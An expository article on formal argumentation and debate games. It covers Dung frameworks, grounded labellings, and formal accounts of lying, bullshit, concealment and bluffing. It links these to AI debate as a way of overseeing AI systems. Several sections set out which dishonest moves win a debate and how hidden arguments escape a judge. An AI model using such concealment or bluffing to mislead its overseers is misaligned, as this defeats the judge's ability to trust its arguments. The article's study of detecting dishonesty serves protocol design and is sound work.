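# Dishonest moves in formal argumentation and debate games

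## Arguments, attacks and debate games

Formal argumentation, a field between logic and artificial intelligence, studies how to draw conclusions from arguments that conflict. Many of its models treat a debate as a game in which players take turns putting forward arguments, some arguments attack others, and a rule determines who has won. Most early models assumed that players put forward only what they believe. A dishonest player may instead assert something it rejects, keep quiet about a counterargument it knows, or bluff in the hope that nobody asks for a defence. Whether such moves help the player depends on the rules of the debate. This question has become more important in practice since AI researchers proposed overseeing AI systems by having two of them argue before a weaker judge, who decides which is right.

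### Frameworks and labels

The basic object is the *argumentation framework*, which Dung (1995) introduced in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. A framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a binary relation recording which argument attacks which. Dung treats an argument as an abstract entity whose role depends solely on its relations to the other arguments. A framework is therefore a directed graph, with arguments as the nodes and attacks as the arrows.

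Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, gives a small example about a bank that has invested heavily in mortgage-backed securities:

- A: The bank, called Hortis, is about to fail, since those securities have ruined it.
- B: Hortis will survive, since the finance minister has promised a state rescue.
- C: The bank's debts are too large for the state to cover.

Argument B attacks A, and C attacks B. The graph is a chain, C → B → A.

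To determine which arguments to accept, we label each one *in* (accepted), *out* (rejected) or *undecided*. Caminada sets three conditions. An argument may be *in* only if all its attackers are *out*. It may be *out* only if at least one attacker is *in*. It may be *undecided* only if neither case applies, so that some attacker is not *out* and no attacker is *in*. A labelling that meets all three conditions is *complete*. Wu and Caminada (2010), in *A Labelling-Based Justification Status of Arguments*, interpret the conditions to mean that a reasonable person can say why they accept an argument, reject it, or have too little ground to do either.

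Some frameworks have several complete labellings. The *grounded labelling* is the most cautious of them, the one with the smallest set of arguments *in*, and every framework has exactly one. For a finite framework the procedure is short:

1. Mark *in* every unlabelled argument whose attackers are all *out*. An argument without attackers qualifies at once.
2. Mark *out* every unlabelled argument that has an attacker marked *in*.
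3. Repeat both steps until a round changes nothing, then mark whatever is left *undecided*.

In the bank example, C has no attackers, so it goes *in*. C attacks B, so B goes *out*. B is A's only attacker, so A goes *in* on the next round. Every argument now has a label, and in this grounded labelling A and C are accepted and B is rejected.

Dung reached the same set of accepted arguments in a different way. A set S defends an argument if S attacks every attacker of that argument, and F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. One starts from the empty set and applies F until the set stops changing. Here F(∅) = {C}, F({C}) = {A, C}, and F({A, C}) = {A, C}. Dung calls the result, the least fixed point of F, the *grounded extension*.

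Caminada gives the three arguments to three people who know different parts of the story. Alex has only A. Charles has A and B. Bob has all three. The same procedure, run on what each of them knows, gives these labels:

| Person | Arguments known | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | A | in | – | – |
| Charles | A, B | out | in | – |
| Bob | A, B, C | in | out | in |

Each argument added at the head of the chain reverses the label of every argument below it, so accepted arguments become rejected and rejected ones become accepted. Alex and Bob agree about the bank, but hearing B would change Alex's mind and not Bob's. Charles's view of A depends on whether C comes up, so anyone who controls that can determine his view.

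In a finite framework the label *undecided* appears only if some of the attacks form a cycle. Dung's opening example illustrates a principle he sums up with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". Citizens of two countries at war are quarrelling. One says that his government cannot negotiate because the other government does not recognise it. The other replies that the failure of recognition is mutual. Each argument now attacks the other, so neither step of the procedure applies and both stay *undecided*. There are two other complete labellings, each of which lets one side win, but the grounded labelling favours neither. The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify withholding recognition. This third argument attacks the reply and has no attacker, so it goes *in*, the reply goes *out*, and the opening argument goes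 *in*.

An argument that attacks itself and has no other attacker is the smallest circle of attacks. Wu and Caminada point out that it cannot be *in*, since its attacker, which is the argument itself, would then have to be *out*, and it cannot be *out*, since its attacker would then have to be *in*. They compare it to the liar paradox.

### Private and public frameworks

A single graph is enough to evaluate a finished body of arguments. A debate needs more than one, because the players know different things. Takahashi and Yokohama, in *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues*, start from a universal framework that contains every argument anyone could construct from all the available information. Each player has a part of it, the player's *private framework*. Whatever is *in* under the grounded labelling of that private framework counts as the player's current belief.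 (Each player also has an estimate of the other's private framework, an *opponent model*.)

Private frameworks grow during the debate. When one player puts forward an argument, the listener adds it to its own framework, along with any further arguments it can now derive from it and every attack in the universal framework that connects the new arguments with each other or with the old ones. The speaker's framework doesn't change. The listener then recomputes the labels, and its beliefs may change. If Charles tells Alex about the minister's promise, Alex's framework grows from {A} to {A, B} and A goes from *in* to *out*. If Bob then mentions the state's finances, A becomes *in* again.

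This model assumes a trusting listener, who never refuses an argument because of who offered it. The listener takes in every argument, always recognises correctly which arguments attack which, and rejects only those it can counter with arguments it already knows. It therefore believes any false argument that it cannot counter.

In addition to the private frameworks, there is a *public framework*, which holds the arguments and attacks put forward so far. In Kokusho and Takahashi's *Evaluation of Dishonest Argumentation based on an Opponent Model*, it starts empty. Each move adds an argument and its attack on the earlier argument it answers, and a pass adds nothing. The public framework therefore contains less than the listener's private one. For example, if a player's new argument also attacks something the same player said earlier, the listener's private framework includes that attack automatically,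 but the public framework lacks it until somebody makes the attack as a move.

Kokusho and Takahashi give two ways to decide the winner when neither player has more to add. In a *persuasion dialogue*, the player who made the opening claim wins if the claim is *in* under the listener's private framework. In a *debate game*, that player wins if the claim is *in* under the public framework, whatever either player believes. (They treat separately the case where a player cannot answer an accusation of hiding something.) Under both rules, an *undecided* claim counts as lost, so an opponent who can produce a stalemate does not need to refute the claim.

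The two rules can give opposite results for the same exchange. Suppose Alex claims A to Charles, who knows about the minister's promise but passes. The public framework contains only A, so Alex wins the debate game, but Charles privately rejects A, so Alex has failed to persuade him. Now suppose Alex claims A to Bob, who answers with B and says nothing more. Alex has no reply. In the public framework B is *in* and A is *out*, so Alex loses the debate game, even though Bob himself accepts A. A judge who sees only the public framework cannot distinguish this exchange from one in which Bob sincerely believed that the state would step in.

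Other versions of the debate game use no labels, and a player who cannot answer loses. *Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (Sakama 2012) studies a game in which players may offer false or inaccurate arguments as a tactic, and *Debate Games in Logic Programming* (Sakama 2013) gives the example of a criminal trial under such rules. The prosecutor claims that the suspect is guilty because he had a motive. The defence replies that there is no evidence. The prosecutor produces an eyewitness, and the defence answers that it was dark and the testimony is not credible. If the prosecutor has nothing to add, the defence wins. The grounded labelling gives the same result if only the attacks the players made are counted: the darkness argument is *in*, the eyewitness *out*, the lack of evidence *in*, and the charge of guilt *out*. In any single line of argument where each move attacks only the one before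 it, the opening claim is labelled *in* if and only if its proponent moved last.

Sakama's players are also more cautious than Takahashi and Yokohama's about what their opponents tell them. Each player stores the opponent's rules separately from its own beliefs. It gives up one of its own rules only if the opponent's argument undercuts that rule and the player has no argument available that defeats the opponent's.

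### Early systems that required honesty

Sakama's game departed from most work on negotiation dialogues, which, as Aubry and Risch observed in *Managing Deceitful Arguments with X-Logics*, assumed ideally honest agents. That assumption fits advertising and political bargaining badly. Yokohama and Takahashi's model in *What should an agent know not to fail in persuasion?* had the same restriction, since a player could offer only the content of an argument that was acceptable given its current knowledge. Takahashi and Yokohama later adapted this model for deception.

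*Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003) gives the fullest account of what an honest player may say. Each player has a private knowledge base of logical formulas, which may be inconsistent and are ranked by how strongly the player believes them. An argument is a pair (H, h), in which H is a consistent set of formulas that implies the conclusion h, and no smaller part of H implies h. One argument undercuts another if its conclusion denies one of the other's premises. Each player also has a public *commitment store*, which lists what it has asserted or accepted so far. A player may build arguments from its own knowledge base together with the other player's commitment store.

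What a player may assert depends on its *assertion attitude*, and what it may accept from the other side depends on a matching *acceptance attitude*:

| Condition on proposition p | Attitude when asserting | Attitude when accepting |
|---|---|---|
| The player has some argument for p | confident | credulous |
| It has an argument for p and no stronger argument for not-p | careful | cautious |
| It has an acceptable argument for p, one that survives all the undercutting it knows of | thoughtful | skeptical |

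Careful and thoughtful players can each assert only part of what a confident player can, but neither is always stricter than the other. Suppose a player's argument for p is stronger than any argument it has for not-p, but a still stronger argument defeats a premise of the argument for p. A careful player can assert p, because it checks only for stronger arguments for not-p, but a thoughtful player cannot. Now suppose the player has a stronger argument for not-p, but a third, even stronger argument defeats it. A thoughtful player can assert p because it follows the exchange to its end, but a careful player cannot. Following the exchange to its end takes more computation, and Parsons and colleagues note that a confident player's assertions are the easiest to compute.

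Elizabeth Sklar, Simon Parsons and Mathew Davies later wrote in *When is it okay to lie?* that the earlier framework barred an agent from uttering anything that contradicted its beliefs. The reason was what they call a social semantics, in which other agents must be able to contest any assertion and refuse it until someone has proved it to their satisfaction. The simplest way to secure this was to let agents assert only what was true as far as they knew.

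That description fits the thoughtful attitude better than the confident one. Read literally, the 2003 definition lets a confident player assert p while holding a better argument against it. A confident Bob could announce that the state will save the bank, because he has an argument for it. No attitude lets players invent premises, since every premise has to come from the player's own knowledge base or the other player's commitments. A designer who adopts these rules to keep debaters honest should therefore check which attitude they impose. The rules also refer to a private knowledge base, so a judge who cannot inspect it cannot tell whether a player has followed them.

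Honesty is still a condition in more recent work. *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mumford and colleagues, 2022) includes a theorem by Andreas Xydis on dialogues whose participants leave parts of their arguments unstated, as people usually do. Logicians call such an argument an enthymeme. Xydis draws one graph of the moves in the dialogue and another of the arguments that can be built from everything the participants have revealed. The theorem shows that each move in the first graph gets the same label as the complete argument its speaker had in mind gets in the second, under the grounded labelling and three other standard ways of evaluating a framework.

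The theorem needs three conditions. Participants must be *sensible*, in that they question only the other side's incomplete arguments and fill in only their own. The dialogue must be *exhaustive*, meaning that participants make every available move. Participants must also be *honest*. An abbreviated argument must come from the complete one its speaker intends, and a speaker who later spells out the intended argument must give that one and not a more convenient substitute. This demand is narrower than sincerity, since it concerns what speakers mean and not whether they believe it. The theorem does not hold without it, because if a speaker can swap in a new meaning under questioning, the label on the move no longer shows the status of the argument the speaker first had in mind.

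### Defeasible reasoning

Rules of this sort mostly govern what a player says, but a player can also mislead by leaving things out. How an omission can mislead depends on the kind of reasoning the listener uses. Classical logic is *monotonic*, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. If a speaker knows a set of premises Δ and reveals only a part of it, Γ, then everything the listener can deduce from Γ also follows from Δ. The listener may miss some conclusions but will draw none that Δ does not support.

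*Defeasible* reasoning lacks this safeguard. Its conclusions hold only as long as nothing counts against them. Most everyday reasoning works this way, and argumentation frameworks are designed to model it. Caminada gives a stock example. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety can fly. A speaker who knows that Tweety is a penguin and omits it has caused a false belief without stating a falsehood, whereas in a classical system the omission would only have left the listener without a conclusion.

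Sakama reports a related result for debate games. The players' rules may contain conditions of the form "unless there is reason to think q", which make the reasoning defeasible. If neither player's beliefs include such conditions, every claim in the debate is credible, meaning roughly that the claimant's own beliefs support it. Dishonest claims in this game therefore require defeasible reasoning. The result depends on the game limiting players to rules they already hold or have heard from the opponent, since someone free to make up facts can lie in classical logic too.

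The effect of an omission is easy to trace in a framework. Removing C from the bank example leaves B with no attacker, so B becomes *in* and A becomes *out*. If Bob wants Alex to stop believing that the bank will fail, he can tell him about the minister's promise and not mention the state's finances. The minister did make the promise, but Alex now rejects a claim that Bob thinks Alex was right to accept.

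## Deciding which moves are dishonest

If Bob tells Alex something true so that Alex will reach a conclusion that Bob rejects, whether the move is dishonest depends on the test. A designer can compare what a player says with what it believes, assess how well the player could defend the statement, or consider what the player wants the listener to conclude. A plain lie is dishonest by all three tests, but they give different results for many other moves that a judge is likely to see.

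### Lies, bullshit and deception

Caminada distinguishes three classes of dishonesty. In the two formulas below, K(p) means the speaker knows that p is true, and ¬p means "not p".

- Lie: the speaker utters p, and K(¬p).
- Bullshit: the speaker utters p, and neither K(p) nor K(¬p).

The second term comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for statements that have no connection to how things are. A liar wants the listener to believe p in particular, while a bullshitter might do equally well by saying the opposite, as long as he appears to know the subject.

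In Caminada's third class, *deception*, the speaker gives correct information that will probably lead the listener to a wrong conclusion. Suppose someone wants a friend to visit for the weekend. The notoriously unreliable local newspaper forecasts good weather, while the much more reliable television news forecasts rain. The host mentions only the newspaper's forecast. Because other authors use "deception" for any successful dishonest act, including lying, *concealment* is a clearer name for withholding a known argument to lead others to a conclusion the speaker rejects.

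Applying the formulas for lies and bullshit requires knowing the truth, which people seldom do on questions worth debating. Caminada therefore restates the classes in terms of arguments, so that a player knows something if it can defend an argument for it against criticism. In the bank example, Bob lies if he says that A should be rejected, because A is *in* in his private framework. He conceals if he gives B to Alex but withholds C. Alex's announcement that the bank will fail is bullshit to some extent, because he has a plausible reason for it but could not answer anyone who mentioned the minister's promise.

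Claims can be more or less bullshit because players can be more or less knowledgeable. When two players disagree about an argument, Caminada counts the one whose position survives when they pool everything they know as more knowledgeable. When they agree, X is at least as knowledgeable as Y if X can defend their position against every critic Y can defend it against. Bob and Alex agree about the bank, but only Bob can defend his view against Charles, so Alex's claim is more bullshit than Bob's. Alex and Charles disagree, and Charles's view survives when they pool A and B, so Charles is more knowledgeable than Alex even though he is wrong about the bank. Caminada accepts this result and compares it to the case of Newton, who knew more than his predecessors although later theories challenged his work.

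This scale does not rank every pair of players. Suppose two people both expect the bank to fail. One can answer the minister's promise but has never considered a foreign buyer, and the other can rule out a buyer but can't answer the promise. Each withstands a critic who would defeat the other, so neither is at least as knowledgeable as the other. A designer who wants to penalise bullshit therefore needs a fixed standard, such as a list of counterarguments that every player must be able to answer.

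The kind of dishonesty to expect depends partly on incentives. Caminada describes a financial adviser who earns commission on what clients buy. The adviser gains if clients believe a particular product is good, so he has a reason to lie or, more likely, to conceal information. If clients pay him by the hour instead, he no longer cares which product they choose. But he still has to appear knowledgeable, and real expertise is hard to acquire, so he has a reason to bullshit.

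In *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014) define a player as lying if it communicates a statement that it believes to be false and intends the listener to believe. The statement may turn out to be true. Their broader definition also covers a player who communicates a statement it believes to be false and intends the listener to think that the player believes it. For example, a crime boss who has identified an undercover agent in his gang tells the agent that there are no informants. He cannot expect the agent to believe this, but he can want the agent to think that the boss believes it.

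Their logic also shows a problem with checking a debate one statement at a time. Suppose a player has no idea whether p is true and no idea whether q is true, but believes they are not both true. If it asserts p and later asserts q, each assertion is only bullshit, but together they say something the player believes is false.

An earlier test by Aubry and Risch is narrower. It counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts the speaker's own knowledge and contains nothing superfluous, so a claim the speaker merely has no grounds for may not qualify. They separately describe a "diluted" argument, in which a salesman says a scooter of his brand will avoid traffic jams because scooters can slip past cars. Each premise is true, but the argument would work for any scooter, so mentioning the brand adds an unnecessary condition.

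### Grades of dishonesty in a debate game

Sakama introduced his debate game in 2012 for arguments in general and restated it in 2013 in logic programming, where a player's beliefs are a set of rules. Claims have a fixed form. The first player opens with (in(X), _), which means "I claim argument X". The opponent answers (out(X), in(Y)), or "X does not hold, because I claim Y". The first player may then answer (out(Y), in(Z)), and so on. Players build arguments from their own rules and from those the opponent has put forward.

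Each new argument must defeat the one it answers. It can *undercut* the earlier argument by showing something that the earlier argument assumed nobody could show. It can also *rebut* the earlier argument by reaching the opposite of one of its conclusions, provided the earlier argument does not undercut it in return.

A rule such as p ← r, not q means that p holds if r holds and nothing shows q. A rule with nothing after the arrow states a fact. ¬p means that p is false, which is stronger than having no reason to believe p. An *answer set* is, roughly, a set of conclusions that the rules jointly support, where "not q" is satisfied as long as q is outside the set. Some programs have several answer sets, just as some argumentation frameworks have several complete labellings.

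Sakama grades a claim by comparing it with the player's answer sets. In the first four examples below, the player makes the same claim, "p holds because q does not", and only the player's beliefs differ.

| Grade | Place of the claim among the player's beliefs | The player's rules |
|---|---|---|
| credible | The conclusion holds in every answer set, for the reason given | p ← not q |
| misleading | The conclusion holds in every answer set, but for another reason | p ← not q; p ← q; q ← |
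| incredible | The conclusion holds in some answer sets but not in all | p ← not q; q ← not p |
| incorrect | The conclusion holds in no answer set, but does not contradict all of them | p ← not q; q ← |
| false | The conclusion contradicts every answer set | p ← not ¬p; ¬p ← |

In the last row the claim is "p holds because nothing shows that it does not", and the player believes ¬p. (Sakama's slides print the first rule of this example as p ← not ¬q. With that rule the player would derive both p and ¬p, and the game requires consistent beliefs, so the table corrects it.)

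The misleading grade is the least familiar. John F. Kennedy said the United States chose to go to the moon because it was hard. An official who agreed with him but told the public the country was going because it was not hard would be making a misleading claim, because the country was going but the official misstated why.

A player is honest in Sakama's sense only if all its claims are credible. Players may combine their own rules with any of the rules they have heard from the opponent, provided the combination is consistent. A claim needs to be credible under only one such combination.

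The criminal trial shows how a dishonest claim arises. The defence has just said that it was dark, so the eyewitness is not credible, and in the version told earlier the prosecutor had no reply. Sakama now gives the prosecutor three more rules:

- It was not dark if there was a light, unless the light was broken.
- There was a light.
- The light was broken.

The prosecutor replies that it was not dark, because a light at the victim's apartment was shining on the suspect when the witness saw him. This argument uses the first two rules and omits the third. It rebuts the defence's argument, so it is a legal move. But the prosecutor does not believe its conclusion, because "it was not dark" appears in none of his answer sets, whichever of the defence's statements he adopts.

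Under Sakama's definitions, the prosecutor's claim that it was not dark is incorrect but not false. Because the light was broken, he has lost his reason for thinking that it was not dark, but he cannot conclude from his own rules that it was dark. He has heard that only from the defence. Under Caminada's formulas, his reply is a lie if he accepts what the defence said about the darkness, and bullshit if he has no view. If he had told the court only that there was a light at the apartment, his statement would have been true but would have concealed that the light was broken.

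For a player who wants to win, Sakama recommends the order credible, incredible, incorrect, false. The player has a reason to be dishonest only when it has no honest counterclaim. It should then prefer an incredible claim, because its beliefs allow at least one consistent view on which the conclusion holds. An incorrect claim comes next, since the player can at least assert it without contradicting what it believes. (He also proves that an honest player who knows strictly more than its opponent wins, and so has no need of any of this.)

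The order ranks claims by how far they are from the player's beliefs, but a claim's chance of success depends on what the opponent can answer. If the defence has a reply to every incorrect claim but none to a false one, the false claim wins. The ranking therefore makes most sense for choosing between claims that would work equally well. Sakama and colleagues likewise tell players never to lie if bullshit would achieve the same objective, never to do either if withholding information would, and to do none of these if a half-truth would. They define a half-truth as a true statement from which the speaker hopes the listener will infer something false. They give moral reasons for the order and also selfish ones, such as lighter punishment for a player who gets caught.

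Sakama leaves misleading claims out of his ranking because he considers them useless, since a player who can make one can always make a credible claim with the same conclusion. But opponents in his game can attack the reasons for a conclusion as well as the conclusion itself, so a misleading claim can still help. Suppose a player has the rules p ← q, p ← not q and q ← not r. It knows nothing about r, so it believes q and therefore p. Its credible argument for p relies on q, which depends on the absence of r. An opponent who knows r can undercut that argument, and the player has no reply. If the player instead opens with the misleading argument that p holds because q does not, the same opponent needs an argument for q to undercut it and has none, so the misleading claim wins. A designer should therefore not ignore this grade.

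### The label test

Takahashi and Yokohama use a simpler definition. A move is *honest* if the argument it puts forward is *in* under the grounded labelling of the speaker's private framework at that moment. Any other move is dishonest. The definition has no grades and does not refer to intentions. Someone with access to the speaker's private framework can apply it mechanically. (They call a move *suspicious* if it fails the same check in the listener's opponent model, so an honest move may look suspicious and a dishonest one may not.)

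The prosecutor's claim about the light fails the test. His argument assumes that the light was working, but he knows it was broken. This knowledge attacks his argument, and nothing attacks that knowledge, so the argument is *out* for him.

Whether Bob's move is dishonest depends on how the designer divides the debate into arguments. If Bob puts forward the whole of argument B, that the state will save the bank because the minister promised it, his move is dishonest because C makes B *out* in his framework. If he says only that the minister made the promise, his move is honest because nothing he knows attacks that statement. Alex can still derive the rest of B, but the test covers only what Bob put forward. Recording complete arguments therefore catches more concealment of this kind than recording bare statements of fact, which lets most of it through.

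Under the label test, a player can also stay honest by avoiding counterarguments. Alex knows only A, so his claim that the bank will fail is honest, however little he has looked into it. The same claim would become dishonest if he learned of the minister's promise and nothing else. Caminada's scale would rate such a player's claims as heavily bullshit. His consultants have a similar motive not to look further, because each further argument takes time and money to find.

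### Where the tests disagree

The table compares the three approaches on five moves that often cause difficulty.

| Move | Caminada | Sakama | Takahashi and Yokohama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserting an argument about which the player is undecided | bullshit | incredible | dishonest |
| Relying on a belief that the opponent has contradicted without giving a reason | depends on whether the player can still defend it | credible | dishonest, if the two statements attack each other |
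| Keeping back a counterargument | concealment, if it leads the listener to a conclusion the player rejects | no grade | no effect on the verdict |
| Bluffing with an argument the player rejects | lie or bullshit | usually incorrect or false | dishonest |
| Arguing for an assigned side that the player rejects | lie | usually incorrect or false | dishonest |

**Undecided arguments.** In the quarrel between the citizens of two warring countries, a speaker who knows both opening arguments has to label both *undecided*. Under the label test, asserting either is no better than asserting something the speaker firmly rejects. Sakama's grades distinguish the two cases. For example, the rules p ← not q and q ← not p have one answer set containing p and another containing q, so claiming p is "incredible", the mildest grade on his list of useful dishonest claims. Caminada also distinguishes arguments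 a reasonable person *can* accept, which are *in* under at least one complete labelling, from those a reasonable person *has to* accept.

This matters in debates about open questions, where a strict label test would forbid both sides from stating their case once they understood each other. A designer could instead allow any argument that is not *out* for the speaker, or let players mark an argument as a possibility. The second choice gives the judge more information, since a player who presents an undecided argument as settled then breaks a rule.

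**Changed beliefs.** Under the label test, whether a move is honest depends on when the player makes it. Alex can honestly claim A at the start, but not after hearing B, and then can again after hearing C. A later change of belief does not make an earlier move dishonest. Takahashi and Yokohama's protocol has no move for withdrawing a claim, so a player who has come to reject its own opening argument can stay quiet and still win if the listener accepts that argument. Each of the player's moves was honest at the time. If the designer wants the final position to be honest as well, the rules need to require players to retract claims they no longer accept.

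The two accounts disagree more sharply when an opponent contradicts a player without giving a reason. Suppose a player believes that the street light was working and the opponent asserts that it was broken. In Takahashi and Yokohama's account, a player who is a trusting listener adds the assertion to its framework. If the two statements attack each other, both become *undecided*, and the player can no longer honestly use its belief. An opponent could therefore make a player's case dishonest by denying each part of it. In Sakama's account, the player may set the opponent's statement aside, and its claim remains credible.

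Sakama's version has the opposite weakness, because it can let a player keep a belief he ought to give up. The prosecutor relies on a rule that an eyewitness provides evidence unless something shows that the witness is not credible. The defence's argument about the darkness undercuts this rule, but the definition lets the prosecutor keep the rule if he has an argument that defeats the defence's, even one he does not believe. He can use the argument about the light, which he rejects, to go on counting the testimony as evidence.

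Takahashi and Yokohama set out to model the hiding of arguments, and describe deception as giving an argument while hiding another that attacks it. Their definition of an honest move does not quite match this description, because a speaker can hide such an argument and still count as honest. In their example, a student urges a friend to join a professor's laboratory because the professor is generous. She doesn't mention that he is also strict, though she knows her friend dislikes strict professors. If she believes that the professor can help her friend with promotion and that this outweighs his strictness, her argument is *in* and the move is honest. Without that belief, her argument is *out* and the move is dishonest.

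Sakama grades moves, and Takahashi and Yokohama label them, so neither approach covers a player who makes no move. Sakama and colleagues do define a case of this kind. A player *withholds information* if it believes something, does not communicate it, and intends the other player not to believe it. When Bob listens to Charles telling Alex about the state's promise and says nothing, he withholds C if he is silent because he wants Alex to remain unaware of the problem, but not if he has merely lost interest.

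Withholding information is not always wrong. Sakama and colleagues give the example of a householder who will not tell a robber where the valuables are. Following the philosopher Thomas Carson, they hold that silence is immoral if there was a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to speak. Their logic cannot express any of these conditions, so a debate designer has to supply the duty to speak. The rules could require players to disclose every attack they know of on the arguments they put forward. The student would then have to mention the professor's strictness, whatever else she believed.

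To *bluff* is to assert an argument one could not defend, hoping that nobody challenges it. Writers use the word in more than one way. Sakama and colleagues note that the logician Hans van Ditmarsch defines bluffing much as they define bullshit, whereas Frankfurt kept the two apart because a bluff typically conveys something false and bullshit need not.

The definition should cover only attacks that the player knows about. Otherwise Alex would be bluffing about the bank because he had never heard of the minister's promise. Bluffing is then close to failing the label test, since an argument is *in* under the grounded labelling only if its proponent can answer every known attack, and every known attack on those answers, without arguing in a circle. The prosecutor's claim about the light is a bluff because he knows that the light was broken, has no answer to that point, and has to hope that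 the defence does not know it.

A bluff can still be honest by the label test if opponents may demand evidence as well as offer counterarguments. Suppose the prosecutor sincerely believes that a witness saw the suspect and knows of no argument against it, but also knows that the witness has left the country and will not testify. His statement that there is an eyewitness is *in* for him, and Sakama would grade it credible. It is still a bluff if the defence can ask him to produce the witness. A designer who wants to deter bluffing should therefore specify what players must produce on request, because comparing their statements with their beliefs would not detect a bluff like this one.

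Lawyers, competitive debaters and AI systems may all be assigned a position they reject. If someone instructs Bob to argue that Hortis will survive, his only argument against A is B, which is *out* for him. Playing B is dishonest under both Sakama's grades and the label test, even if everyone present knows about the instruction. Bob can stay honest by passing, but then he loses.

The definition based on intention helps Bob only a little. If the judge knows that Bob did not choose his side, Bob cannot expect the judge to think he believes B, so he does not intend to deceive anyone about his beliefs. But if he is trying to win, he still intends the judge to believe that the bank will survive, which is enough for a lie under Sakama and colleagues' broader definition. He avoids lying under that definition only if he wants the judge to consider the argument without necessarily accepting it.

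Sakama and colleagues' example of a lawyer suggests a more practical standard. Their lawyer is willing to present only the facts that favour the client, but not to bullshit or lie. For an assigned debater, this means the honesty test applies to factual statements but not to the conclusion, which is set by the side the debater represents. Bob could tell the judge about the minister's promise, but could not say that the state has enough money to keep it. He could also say nothing about the state's finances, so the judge will hear of them only if the opponent knows argument C and uses it.

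## Working out what a dishonest move does to the result

If Bob hides argument C, the verdict on the bank changes only if nobody else brings C up. Many dishonest moves make no difference, because someone answers them or the claim would have failed anyway. A judge can tell which ones mattered by labelling two frameworks, one with everything the players knew and one with what they said.

### Comparing two labellings

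1. Pool the players' private frameworks as they stood before the debate, add every attack between the pooled arguments, and work out the grounded labelling.
2. Work out the grounded labelling of the public framework as it stands at the end.
3. Compare the two labels of the disputed claim. If they differ, list the arguments and attacks that appear in only one of the frameworks.
4. Add each missing item to the public framework, or remove each extra one, and label again. Try them singly first and then in combination. Whatever brings back the pooled label is what made the difference.

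*Strategic Argumentation* (Governatori, Maher and Olivieri, 2021) draws the same distinction between an "omniscient" framework and a common one that grows as the players speak. In its model, an attack holds whether or not any player has noticed it. Step 1 adds every attack for the same reason.

In the debate where Alex claims A and Bob answers only with B, the pool is C → B → A, which makes A *in*, but the public framework is B → A, which makes A *out*. The public framework lacks only C, and adding it makes A *in* again, so Bob's silence about C changed the result.

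If an argument appears only in the pool, nobody mentioned it, and if it appears only in the public framework, somebody made it up during the debate. This doesn't establish whether the argument is true, since the players may all be missing the same fact.

A mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty either. Players forget things, and some protocols stop them from using arguments they have. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (2020) gives an example in which a limit of one argument per turn leaves a player without a legal reply, although she holds the arguments she needs to win. This can happen if two arguments already stand against her claim and each of her turns must leave the claim accepted. A judge who finds a mismatch should therefore check whether the player had a chance to use her arguments.

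### Hidden and invented arguments in a chain

In a chain of attacks, the comparison only requires counting arguments. Labels alternate from the last argument, which is *in*, back to the disputed claim, so the claim is *in* if an even number of arguments follow it. *Two Party Immediate Response Disputes* (Dunne and Bench-Capon, 2001) uses an equivalent rule that also counts the claim, so an attack has failed when the total is odd.

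The bank example has two arguments above A. Add a fourth argument, D, that a foreign lender has offered the state enough money to cover the bank's debts. D attacks C, so three arguments now stand above A and A is *out*. Hiding any one of them gives these results:

| Hidden argument | Arguments still connected above A | Label of A |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | out |
| D | 2 | in |
| C | 1 | out |
| B | 0 | in |

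Hiding the last argument always reverses the verdict. Hiding one lower down also disconnects everything above it, so if C is missing, D has nothing left to attack. Hiding the argument in position k above the claim leaves k − 1 arguments connected to the claim, which is then *in* if k is odd. Someone who wants A accepted can therefore gain by hiding B or D, but not C. In a chain, players gain only by hiding arguments that help the other side and that the other side doesn't know.

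Outside a chain, hiding an argument may not change the result. If parliament has also refused to approve any rescue, that fact attacks B too. As long as somebody mentions it, B stays *out* even if Bob hides C. When two arguments attack each other, hiding a third that would break the tie leaves both *undecided*, which defeats the claim under rules that count *undecided* as lost.

Inventing an argument also changes the count by one. Suppose there is no foreign lender, and Bob makes up D after somebody has raised C. The public framework is again D → C → B → A, and A is *out*. The framework would be the same if the loan were real, and only the pool would differ.

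The two tactics differ in how others can undo them. Once Bob has mentioned the loan, anyone with a counterargument can refute it, for instance by reporting that the lender has denied making an offer, and people who know nothing about the loan can ask about it. But someone else can put forward a hidden argument only if they already know it, and the others can't tell from the public framework what to look for. A different argument against B would repair the verdict just as well, if someone knows one.

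A liar may also refute himself. Governatori and colleagues discuss a murder case in which the accuser says that the suspect's identity card was near the scene, and the suspect replies that someone had stolen it. The accuser then says that only the suspect was near the scene, and the suspect answers that he was at "facility A" at the time. Nobody can enter facility A without an identity card, so his alibi refutes his earlier lie that the card had been stolen.

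The accuser could not have made this point at the start, because it depends on something only the suspect knew. Governatori and colleagues add that if the suspect had bribed the accuser's representative to leave out the claim that nobody else was near the scene, the alibi would never have come up and the lie would have gone unrefuted. A judge who looked only for missing counterarguments to the lie would overlook this omission, since the missing claim matters because it prompts the alibi, not because it attacks the story about the card.

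Players can even gain by withholding support for their own side. In another of their examples, everyone knows the facts a, d and f, and the proponent wants to establish b. It can argue directly from a to b, or from d to c and then from c to b. The direct argument wins. If the proponent uses the longer one, the opponent can take c, derive e from it, and argue from e and f that b is false. But suppose the private rules are different, and the opponent can derive c from f and argue from c and d that b is false. The proponent then needs its argument from d to "not c" as well as the direct one, which would lose alone. So players may leave out arguments for their own side simply because the other side could build on them, and such an omission is weak evidence about their honesty.

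### When the better-informed player wins

Sakama gives two general results on when players need dishonesty to win his debate game. One is that players whose rules contain no default assumptions ("unless there is reason to think q") make only credible claims.

He defines an argument as a sequence of rules in which, for each condition of a rule, a later rule establishes it, so the sequence ends in plain facts. Without default assumptions, nothing can block a rule once its conditions hold, so everything the argument concludes follows from the rules it uses. If those rules are the player's own, their conclusions belong to the player's single answer set, for the reason the player gave.

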